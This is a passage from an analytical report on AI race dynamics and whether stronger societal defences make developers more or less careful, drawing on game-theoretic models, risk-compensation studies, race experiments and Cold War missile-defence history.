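*e* = (*P* + *F*) / (*P* + *A*).

Defences against a hostile winner shrink the top of the enmity fraction, and defences against accidents shrink the bottom. The invented values from the first section (a prize of 60, a feared loss of 40 and an accident cost of 200) give an enmity of 0.38. With five teams that know nothing about capability, and *µ* = 1, the risk of disaster is 48 per cent. Halving only the feared loss lowers the risk to 35 per cent. Halving the accident cost as well raises it to 60 per cent, which is higher than with no new defences. But each disaster then does half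 as much harm, so the expected harm to a team is 60, compared with 96 without new defences. A policy can therefore make disasters more likely while reducing expected harm, which is one reason people who agree about the facts may disagree about resilience.

### When safer technology makes a race riskier

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft about international races for risky technologies, models what happens when researchers make the technology itself safer. Two states compete to be first to use a powerful technology, such as a new cyberweapon. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, from level 2, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a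 disaster that hurts both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster, which gives both states a reason to wait. The harm to a state is 0 if it wins, *e* if it loses and 1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues assume that *e* is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger each time a state uses it, but it also tempts states that were holding back, which can raise the overall chance of disaster. Suppose two states are tied at level 2 under the draft's settings for low enmity (*e* = 0.3). While the powerful version carries a risk above roughly 21 per cent, both can stick to the weaker one, and the chance that the race ever ends in disaster is about 9 per cent. Once researchers bring the risk just below 21 per cent, both states switch to the powerful version and the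 chance of disaster rises to about 22 per cent. Researchers then have to cut the risk to about 8 per cent before the two states are as safe as they were at the start.

This is a best case, since Stafford and colleagues always pick the safest equilibrium available. Raising enmity never lowers the risk in their model. But when enmity is high, the states are already reckless, so safety research reduces their caution less and is more likely to lower the risk. They suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety advances in weapons technology until these add up to a large one.

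They also found that a clear leader can make a race safer or more dangerous than a tie. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that doesn't much mind losing waits until it has caught up. The danger comes from a laggard that hates losing and whose cruder technology still has a fair chance of working. That matches *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where participants who lagged chose unsafe development more often. Resilience could calm such a laggard by making defeat less frightening. It could also make the laggard's crude weapon less likely to succeed, since an attack may fail against good defences. However, defences that stop only the weaker versions of a technology could backfire by leaving the riskiest version as the only one worth using.

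A small addition to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows the same problem with public defences. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster was 50 per cent. Suppose that society's defences contain some failures before they become disasters, and that the winner keeps a working AI after a contained failure. If the defences contain one failure in five, the teams halve their safety level and the risk rises to 60 per cent. If they contain a third, the teams take no precautions and the risk reaches 67 per cent. The risk falls below the original 50 per cent only if the defences contain more than half of all failures.

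Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a much milder response. In his model, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. In the baseline they devote half, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Gan took both the time and the risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats the risk as the upper end of a range. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. In equilibrium, however, they raise the share devoted to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tried,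 faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain in safety. Less productive safety research also speeds up the race in this model, because a month's delay then provides less protection.

Changing how much an early finish matters has a far stronger effect on the race in Gan's model. When he halved the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, the laboratories cut capability research to 8 per cent of their computing power, took 29 months to finish and ran a 49 per cent risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads greatly improve the chance of winning. This is only partly encouraging for resilience, because the prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership, which public defences barely affect.

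*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competitive AI development and finds that subsidising a developer much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. A government that pays for defensive AI through the laboratory it trusts most would therefore want to know how much more careful that laboratory is than its rivals.

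### Does the cost of disaster deter anyone?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a single choice by each of two countries to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to succeed, and the first to do so gets more than the second. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, less than one half. If either accelerates, both incur a shared cost *c*, whoever wins.

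Writing *S* for the difference between coming first and coming second, accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace pays if

(0.5 − *x*) × *S* > *c*.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. When *c* is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable. Suppose *x* is 0.2, *S* is 80 and *c* is 30. A country that accelerates gains 24 but loses 30, so restraint can hold. If better defences lower *c* to 20 without changing *S*, restraint is no longer stable. To restore it, the defences would also have to bring *S* below about 67.

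Mutual acceleration is stable in both situations. A country whose rival accelerates will bear *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so *c* does not affect its decision, however large it is. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways for countries to verify each other's restraint. They also modelled a longer race in which countries invest round after round and earn something from ordinary AI progress before AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, whether restraint holds depends largely on those earnings. Resilience could matter here too, because a hasty programme would earn more before AGI in a society that copes well with small accidents.

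*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race that is already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe ruins both sides equally. Waiting doesn't protect a player from its rival's mistakes, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when either deploys. Worse catastrophes only widen what Tan calls the suicide region, the range of conditions in which players deploy even though the expected result is a loss. If Tan is right, making accidents less severe wouldn't speed up the race, because their severity wasn't slowing it. Resilience could still help by making it less bad to lose the race. Tan suggests sharing the prize, which would have a similar effect, and making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm. Better defences might weaken the second remedy, since less harm would usually mean smaller damages.

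The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if a player can't reduce the danger by being careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that a player can. A state that pauses to make its system safe, and wins anyway, causes no catastrophe, so caution has some value even against a rival that races. For two evenly matched states, with a 15 per cent risk from racing and little technological uncertainty, the model's formulas give two thresholds. If winner takes all, a state should join a rival's pause once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the value of winning. It should pause even while its rival races once that harm exceeds about 8.9 times the value of winning.

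Reducing the first-mover advantage by 30 per cent lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, which makes a pause easier to sustain. The same defences could undo this gain if they also reduce the harm from losing control. A harm of 2 was originally enough for a mutual pause to hold, but if the defences cut it to 0.5, it falls below both new thresholds and only racing is stable. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, the result depends on the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Here that ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.47.

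### Defences that keep growing

All these calculations treat resilience as a one-time change. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The threshold could stand for progress in alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared. There is no risk while the best AI model stays below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves by advancing together at the speed of the threshold.

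In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant *λ* whenever the best model is above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Equal firms cannot sustain restraint if *λ* is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*). Racing is unstable if *λ* is above (1 − *g*) × *α*. Between these limits, either restraint or racing can last.

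With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.6, both racing and pacing are stable. Defences that halve the risk to 0.3 leave only racing stable. If preparedness instead grows faster, at *g* = 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer stable at the original risk of 0.6. With both changes, racing and pacing are both stable again. Lower risk means a firm loses less by running ahead of society's preparations, while faster preparation lets firms grow more without running ahead, so racing adds less growth.

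Firms that pace themselves advance as fast as the threshold does, which is always slower than racing. Faster preparation makes this slowdown easier to sustain but also smaller. Pacing halves the speed of development at *g* = 0.5, but cuts it by only a quarter at *g* = 0.75. Fudenberg and Koh take *g* as given, however. If the best defences depended on the newest models, the threshold would partly depend on the firms' own speed, which would give them a new reason to go faster.

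Attackers may not let defences grow steadily either. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cybersecurity arms race in which attacker and defender both invest in AI. The defender can start with the advantage, meaning that an extra unit of defence does more good than an extra unit of attack does harm. But the defender's investment increases the attacker's return on further investment, so the advantage can shrink as defence expands.

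### A worked example

A game small enough to solve by hand combines the two effects of resilience. Two developers each choose to be careful or hasty. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. An accident can happen only if the winner was hasty, in which case it has probability *p* = 0.1 and lowers each developer's payoff by *D*. Winning adds *W* to a developer's payoff and losing subtracts *L*, so the stakes are *W* + *L*.

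Against a careful rival, haste raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent and the chance of an accident from zero to 8 per cent. It pays if

0.3 × (*W* + *L*) > 0.8 × *p* × *D*.

Against a hasty rival, haste raises the chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent, but the chance of an accident only rises from 8 to 10 per cent. It pays if

0.3 × (*W* + *L*) > 0.2 × *p* × *D*.

The table applies these conditions to developers who race mainly from fear and to those who race mainly for the prize. It also shows how confident a developer must be that its rival is careful before the developer gains by being careful too.

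| Case | *W* | *L* | *D* | Stable outcomes | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly fear | 5 | 15 | 100 | Both careful, or both hasty | 67% |
| Mainly fear, losing costs nothing | 5 | 0 | 100 | Both careful | None |
| Mainly fear, cheaper accidents | 5 | 15 | 60 | Both hasty | No amount is enough |
| Mainly fear, both changes | 5 | 0 | 60 | Both careful, or both hasty | 8% |
| Mainly prize | 15 | 5 | 100 | Both careful, or both hasty | 67% |
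| Mainly prize, losing costs nothing | 15 | 0 | 100 | Both careful, or both hasty | 42% |
| Mainly prize, both changes | 15 | 0 | 60 | Both careful, or both hasty | 92% |

Removing the fear of losing makes fearful developers careful whatever their rival does. Making accidents less harmful instead makes them hasty whatever their rival does. With both changes, the developers can settle into either mutual care or mutual haste, as they could at the start, but care is much easier to sustain because each needs to be only 8 per cent sure that its rival is careful, down from 67 per cent. Between developers who race for the prize, the same two changes make care harder to sustain, because each now needs to be 92 per cent sure that the other is careful.

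Both conditions depend on *W*, *L* and *D* only through the ratio of *W* + *L* to *D*. As in the first section's simpler calculation, resilience therefore calms the race only if it reduces the stakes by a larger proportion than the accident cost. For the fearful developers, the two changes cut the stakes by 75 per cent and the accident cost by 40 per cent. For those who race for the prize, the stakes fall by only 25 per cent.

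Resilience can still reduce expected accident losses without calming the race. If both developers were going to be hasty anyway, cutting *D* from 100 to 60 lowers each side's expected accident loss from 10 to 6. If both would have been careful, the same cut makes them hasty and raises the expected loss from zero to 6. On accident losses alone, the cut is worth making if there was more than a 60 per cent chance that both were going to be hasty. Someone who thinks developers are already ignoring accident risks could sensibly support it, even if they expect it to remove any remaining caution.

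In the example, both sides have the same defences. If defences remove only one developer's fear of defeat, that developer will be careful whatever its rival does, and the unprotected rival does best to be careful too. But protecting one side may frighten the other. If the unprotected developer's feared loss rises from 15 to more than about 22, it will hurry even against a careful rival. How likely this is depends on the security dilemma, which the game does not include.

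The model also leaves out treaties, inspections and repeated dealings, all of which could help two developers settle on caution. Real developers can choose how hasty to be, and they compete with more than one rival. *D* covers only the harm an accident does to the developers themselves. If most of the harm falls on other people, a defence that protects the public may change *D* very little, so it could save many lives without making any developer hastier.

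The developers in the game also know exactly how well the defences work. Suppose an accident still causes a loss of 100, but both fearful developers believe that new defences have cut the loss to 60. They will both be hasty, and each will face an expected loss of 10 that it could have avoided if both had been careful.

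## Experiments and field studies on protection and risk-taking

The case against resilience depends on how many more risks people take when something protects them. If a safety measure cuts the harm from each risky act by a fraction *r*, total harm returns to its old level only when people take 1/(1 − *r*) times as many risks. They would have to take twice as many to cancel a measure that halves the harm, and ten times as many to cancel one that removes 90 per cent of it. A smaller increase offsets only part of the measure's benefit, while a larger one leaves total harm higher than before. This calculation covers only the people whom the measure protects, and everyone else faces the extra risk without the protection.

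### Cars

The economist Sam Peltzman started the modern argument in 1975 with a study of the safety devices that American law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the devices. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset this benefit almost exactly by taking about 20 per cent more risk. By his estimates, the rules saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

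Critics objected that he had combined deaths the rules could affect with deaths they couldn't, such as those of motorcyclists. When they separated the two, they found that regulation had saved lives and that pedestrian deaths hadn't changed. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used national figures over time. They found partial compensation, with some extra risk-taking but a much larger direct effect from the devices.

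National trends are weak evidence either way, since a lot besides car design changed in those years. Cohen and Einav (2003) made a better comparison in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, because American states made seat belts compulsory at different times. They tracked belt use and deaths in every US jurisdiction from 1983 to 1997, and allowed for possible differences between people who choose to wear belts and those who don't. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died after the laws took effect. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this, and the laws were associated with a 4 to 6 per cent fall in deaths among people in cars. Belts saved fewer lives than the government's road safety agency had estimated. Faster driving might explain some of the gap, but the estimate might also have been too high.

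Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original result and added 22 years of data. According to FORRT's replication atlas, a database of repeated studies, their updated estimate is that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduce deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. The evidence now suggests that ordinary drivers respond to seatbelts with little extra risk-taking, or at least far too little to cancel the benefit.

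*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studied Formula One drivers, who, unlike ordinary drivers, are racing each other. It estimated that they drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, this fully offset the safety changes on average, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged. The drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them. Many resilience measures are similar, because they limit the damage after something has gone wrong. The evidence comes from a small number of unusually bold competitors in one sport, but it suggests that studies of commuters may understate how much rivals would offset added safety by taking more risks.

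Developers, unlike drivers, would bear little of the harm from their own accidents, so protecting the public may not change their behaviour much. But if they are cautious because they care about the public or fear regulators, they might take more risks once the public seemed safe. Studies of drivers can't show which is more likely.

### Preventive HIV drugs

Medical trials can assign protection at random, which traffic studies can't. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, and health officials worried that users would stop using condoms. In the iPrEx trial, 2,499 men and transgender women who have sex with men took either the drug or a placebo, without knowing which. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* compared participants who believed they were taking the drug with those who believed they were taking the placebo.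 Believing they had the drug was not associated with an increase in receptive anal sex without a condom. The risk ratio was 0.9, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 1.4, so a sizeable increase remains possible. The two groups also differed before the trial, when those who later believed they had the drug reported an average of 12.8 receptive partners, compared with 7.7 among the others.

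A deeper problem is that people change their behaviour because they know they are protected, and blinding takes that knowledge away. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* points out that the usual comparisons in a placebo trial therefore can't measure risk compensation at all. In the early trials, participants didn't even know whether the drug worked, as *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* notes.

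The evidence is more mixed when people know they are taking PrEP. The 2018 review *Efficacy and Safety of Oral TDF-Based Pre-exposure Prophylaxis* found that condom use changed similarly among people with and without PrEP in randomised trials, some of them open-label. In observational studies, condom use among people taking PrEP was stable or slightly lower, although one study reported a significant rise in sex without condoms. Rates of other sexually transmitted infections rose in some studies and stayed level or fell in others. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic for two years, without a comparison group. Their condom use fell, while their number of partners stayed the same. A 2026 review of West and Central Africa, *HIV Preventive Measures’ Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, reports a four-country study that linked greater use of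 PrEP to more sex without condoms, and two other studies with results in the same direction.

None of this comes close to cancelling the protection against HIV. PROUD, an English trial, randomly assigned 544 men to get PrEP immediately or a year later, and everyone knew which group they were in. HIV infections were 86 per cent lower among those who got it immediately, and that figure already includes the effect of any change in their behaviour. Any harm from riskier behaviour would come from other infections, which condoms prevent and PrEP doesn't. Similarly, good screening of DNA orders might make an AI company more relaxed about releasing a model that is also useful for cyberattacks, which the screening wouldn't prevent.

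### Building behind levees

Flood protection is closer to societal resilience, because a levee protects a whole district and many people make the risky decisions years later. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that flood works in the United States encouraged building on land that would still flood occasionally. A levee stops the small floods that would have reminded people of the danger, but a very large flood can still overflow it. If the levee stops nine floods in ten but the property behind it becomes ten times as valuable, the average loss stays the same but is concentrated in one flood instead of spread over ten.

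After a hurricane flooded New Orleans in 1965, the US Army Corps of Engineers set out to build better levees. Raymond Burby, in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006), reported that the Corps expected 79 per cent of the project's benefits to come from new development the levees would allow. Hurricane Katrina broke through the levees in 2005. Not all of the development was a mistake, since people used the land for decades. But it was a mistake to count the benefits of building there without fully counting the damage a levee failure would cause. Someone who values resilience because it allows AI models to spread more widely could make the same error.

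Field comparisons are difficult because governments tend to build levees where people already live. The Jamuna River in Bangladesh allows a better comparison than most because only one bank has a levee. *The Interplay between Structural Flood Protection, Population Density, and Flood Mortality* (Ferdous et al., 2020) found that population density had grown faster where protection was stronger. Death rates in the 2017 flood were lower in the less protected areas, perhaps because people there were more used to floods. One river and one flood can't establish a general rule, but the findings fit a worry about AI that traffic data can't address, that long periods without small disasters may leave people less ready for a large one.

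### Groups facing a shared loss

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which 180 students played a game in groups of six, starting with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group raised €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability that the experimenters set at 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

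| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected money left if everyone pays €20 | Expected money left if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups clearly did less to prevent the loss when it became less likely, but whether this cancelled the benefit depended on how far the danger fell. When failure carried a 90 per cent chance of loss, half the groups failed, so a group's overall chance of loss was about 45 per cent. When failure carried a 50 per cent chance, nine in ten groups failed, and the overall chance was again about 45 per cent. These groups saved some money but were no safer. At 10 per cent, every group failed, but the overall chance of loss was only 10 per cent. These figures are rough because each version had only ten groups. Still, reduced effort seems to have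 offset the benefit of moderate protection the most, while strong protection helped even though it removed nearly all the reason to cooperate.

The students facing a 10 per cent risk of loss were sensible to give up a costly precaution that would have prevented very little. They could expect to keep €36 by paying nothing, while cooperating would have left them with at most €20 on average.

In later experiments on climate negotiations, players who knew where the dangerous threshold lay nearly always avoided it, even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where it lay. AI developers face the same uncertainty, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it could escape control. Better defences might raise that threshold, but if developers can't tell by how much, a treaty to stay below it may be no easier to keep. These games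 also leave out rivalry, since a player can free-ride on the others but wins no prize for beating them.

### The prospect of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Climate researchers have long worried that even talking about it would weaken support for cutting emissions. The worry about defensive AI is similar in that people would be reacting to protection they have heard about but don't yet have.

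Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*, told some of their more than 650 participants about aerosol injection, then let everyone offset carbon emissions with real money. Those who had been told about it offset more than those who hadn't. The data suggested that they saw the technology itself as a threat. Information about AI-driven defences against engineered viruses might likewise alarm people about the viruses, at least at first.

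Wording can reverse this. *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi et al., 2019), an American survey experiment, found that people who read about geoengineering as a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. Describing geoengineering as disastrous also reduced support for cuts, while describing it as a small part of the answer reduced support less. Overselling resilience as a way to make powerful AI safe could similarly reduce support for caution.

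In a third experiment, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022, *Anticipating Moral Hazard Undermines Climate Mitigation in an Experimental Geoengineering Game*) had one player act as a policymaker, who decided whether to use geoengineering, and the rest act as citizens, who could pay to help prevent a simulated disaster. The citizens kept paying even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected them to stop and so held the technology back, which left everyone worse off. So fear of risk compensation can do harm even when no risk compensation occurs. A government would need good evidence that better hospital security encourages AI companies to take more risks before refusing to fund it for that reason.

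These participants were all members of the public making small decisions. An AI company has shareholders, a business plan and staff who want to ship the product, and it could notice much sooner than a survey respondent that a precaution has become less necessary.

### Laboratory races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company competing in a technological race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up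 to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the experiment.

Lowering the maximum chance of a setback is a reasonable proxy for better protection against one's own accidents. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare maximums of 60 and 90 per cent, and players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in both. In a 10 per cent version added later, they did so 64 per cent of the time. If the lower risk caused that increase, players did compensate, but only slightly. Unsafe choices rose by about a seventh when the maximum fell by five-sixths, from 60 to 10 per cent. For a winner with an average record, the chance of a setback would have fallen from roughly 33 to 6 per cent.

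Even this small increase is uncertain. In the 10 per cent version, 69 per cent of players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, and the two took place months apart. When Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allowed for paired players influencing each other, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is also weaker than the title suggests. It came from an analysis they hadn't planned, and its significance depended on whether they accounted for a player's first move. The opponent's last choice predicted behaviour better. If it was unsafe, the odds that a player would also choose unsafe development roughly doubled.

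The payoffs help explain why greater danger deterred so few. Over an average race of nine rounds, a player who always chose safe development against an opponent who never did could expect about 5 units. Matching the opponent brought an expected 27 units at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and about 7 at 90 per cent, so taking the risk was better than losing the race in both cases. If the loser also received 40 units, as a rough equivalent of defences that make a rival's victory less harmful, the safe player could expect about 45. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that player would then do better than one who copied a reckless opponent.

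Fernández Domingos and Han didn't test whether better defences calm a race by lowering the stakes, because they kept the prize and the loser's position the same throughout. A limited search found no laboratory race that varied them by changing a player's defences. The older contest experiments that they review give some indirect support for the idea that lower stakes reduce risk-taking, since people often took greater risks when the winner took more of the reward. To calm a race in this way, resilience would have to reduce the winner's share. Setbacks in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also hurt only the player who had been careless, so it can't show what people do when their accidents would harm a rival or the public.

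Researchers could cheaply run the missing versions of these experiments with AI models as players, but the results might be misleading. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models playing idealised AI races followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Tabletop exercises

Officials and experts have also played through AI crises in tabletop exercises, where they can explain their decisions. RAND has run 52 sessions of about two hours each, across nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the programme. In one scenario, Two Moonshots, players learned that China was starting a US$200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government help.

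Predd and colleagues found that the players' advice varied with which danger worried them more. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Better defences could therefore have moved players either way, depending on which fear they eased. But these views, like the players' beliefs about first-mover advantage, may not have caused the advice.

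Players in other exercises wanted more resilience but were not asked what they would do once they had it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident while several countries and groups race to obtain similar weapons. The participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. Players also stressed building resilience beforehand in four sessions on a different crisis, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports three more exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

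None of the published summaries describes a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended countries, but one would be simple to add. Half the groups playing Two Moonshots could be told at the start that American power and water systems had just withstood a realistic AI-driven attack, and the other half that the systems had failed. If the first half recommended a slower programme than the second, that would support the calming argument. A faster programme would support its critics, particularly if players said they were less worried about accidents. Six sessions could detect only a very large difference, and officials might choose differently in a two-hour game because they know that no real city will lose its water.

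## Historical cases of defence and arms competition

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to protect their people from nuclear missiles, radioactive fallout and biological weapons, and each had to interpret the other's defences. These cases come largely from one rivalry, in which both sides had many other reasons to build weapons, so they can show how a defence might provoke a rival but not how often this happens.

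| Question | Missile defence | Civil defence | Biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did it protect? | Cities or missile silos, depending on the design | People in cities | Soldiers and civilians |
| Could rivals tell it from offence? | Only partly | Shelters more easily than evacuation | Often not, especially inside laboratories |
| Did both sides have it? | Yes, but seldom on the same scale | Yes, though Soviet plans were larger | Yes |
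| What did competition do next? | Moved to multiple warheads, then to ways around the defences | Changed little | The Soviet Union built weapons in secret |

### The case against defending cities

By 1966 the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down nuclear missiles, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one too. Late that year McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, advised against defending American cities from a large Soviet attack, because he expected the Soviet Union to add enough missiles to cancel most of the benefit. He gave these estimates of American deaths in a nuclear war in 1976, in millions:

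| US missile defence | Soviet Union strikes first | Same, after a Soviet build-up | United States strikes first | Same, after a Soviet build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| Light, with extra cover for 25 cities ($9.9 billion) | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Heavy, with extra cover for 50 cities ($19.4 billion) | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

The light defence would have saved 85 million people in a Soviet first strike if the Soviet Union had done nothing in response to the defence, but only 10 million if the Soviet Union had added 200 mobile missiles.

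McNamara thought that Soviet leaders would judge an American defence by how well it would work after an American first strike. Such a strike would destroy many Soviet missiles, leaving fewer for the defence to stop. With the heavy system, the United States could have attacked first and expected to lose 5 million people instead of 80 million. Soviet leaders couldn't be sure that the prospect of losing 5 million people would still deter an American attack, even if the United States had built the system only to save lives.

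The cost of offsetting the American defence depended on how much damage the Soviet Union thought it needed to threaten. If it thought 22 million American deaths were enough to deter an attack, it could offset each dollar of American defence with 25 cents of missiles. If it wanted to be able to kill 66 million, it would have to spend about $1.67. Whether the defence was good value for money therefore depended on the attacker's aim. Something similar may apply to AI-enabled cyberattacks, since a gang that wants to break into any one hospital needs much less than a state that wants to disable them all.

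The United States had the best-documented reaction to a missile defence in these years. McNamara planned on the assumption that the Soviet Union would defend its major cities by the early 1970s. As a hedge against that, and against better Soviet missiles, the United States sped up development of a new submarine missile, Poseidon, and ordered the Minuteman III, which carried three separately aimed warheads. *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (McNamara, 1967) puts the number of American Minuteman and Polaris launchers in 1967 at 1,656. McNamara's projection for 1976 had about the same number of missiles, 1,683, but they carried 6,931 warheads. The Moscow defence system was on course to have about 96 launchers. The United States deployed the multiple warheads even though the Soviet Union never built a nationwide defence.

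### From Sentinel to the 1972 treaty

McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967. National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused by the talk. Kosygin replied that an antimissile system was "intended not for killing people but for saving human lives", according to Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*.

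In September 1967, McNamara warned publicly that a heavy American missile defence would push the Soviet Union to build more missiles. In the same speech, he announced a lighter system against China, called Sentinel (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). Halperin's *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* explains this puzzling decision through bureaucratic and domestic politics. Governments can build defences for reasons that have little to do with a rival, who must still interpret them.

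The Nixon administration decided that Sentinel was too ambiguous. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird told the Senate that it could look like the start of a thick defence of cities, or like protection against any Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, whose main purpose was to protect American missile silos. This made American retaliation more secure while leaving Soviet and American cities about as vulnerable as before. Safeguard used much the same interceptors as Sentinel, so a rival could learn more from their location than from their design.

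The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The American site in North Dakota operated only from October 1975 to February 1976, when Congress decided to stop funding it.

### Did restraint slow the build-up?

Trachtenberg and colleagues set out to rebut the idea that American weapons drove the arms race. They point out that the Soviet Union expanded its missile forces faster after the United States scaled back its defences. They also quote Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's Secretary of Defense, who told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". An official Pentagon history that they cite found complex patterns of mutual influence rather than a simple cycle of action and reaction.

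Soviet officials gave a more specific explanation in interviews for a 1995 study, which the National Security Archive made public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The study concluded that the number of Soviet missiles depended mainly on a huge defence industry's need for steady production. But it also found that the Soviet Union responded to improvements in American technology.

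This evidence counts strongly against the hope that one side's restraint will automatically produce the other's. McNamara himself reported in his memorandum that Soviet missile deployment had accelerated before the United States had decided to deploy any defence. The evidence counts less against the claim that defences influence which weapons a rival builds. The treaty didn't limit multiple warheads, so each side could still add them for other reasons, such as hitting more targets. A similar problem could arise with AI if resilience eased a government's fears but its laboratories and contractors still wanted to grow.

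### Star Wars and the weapons of 2018

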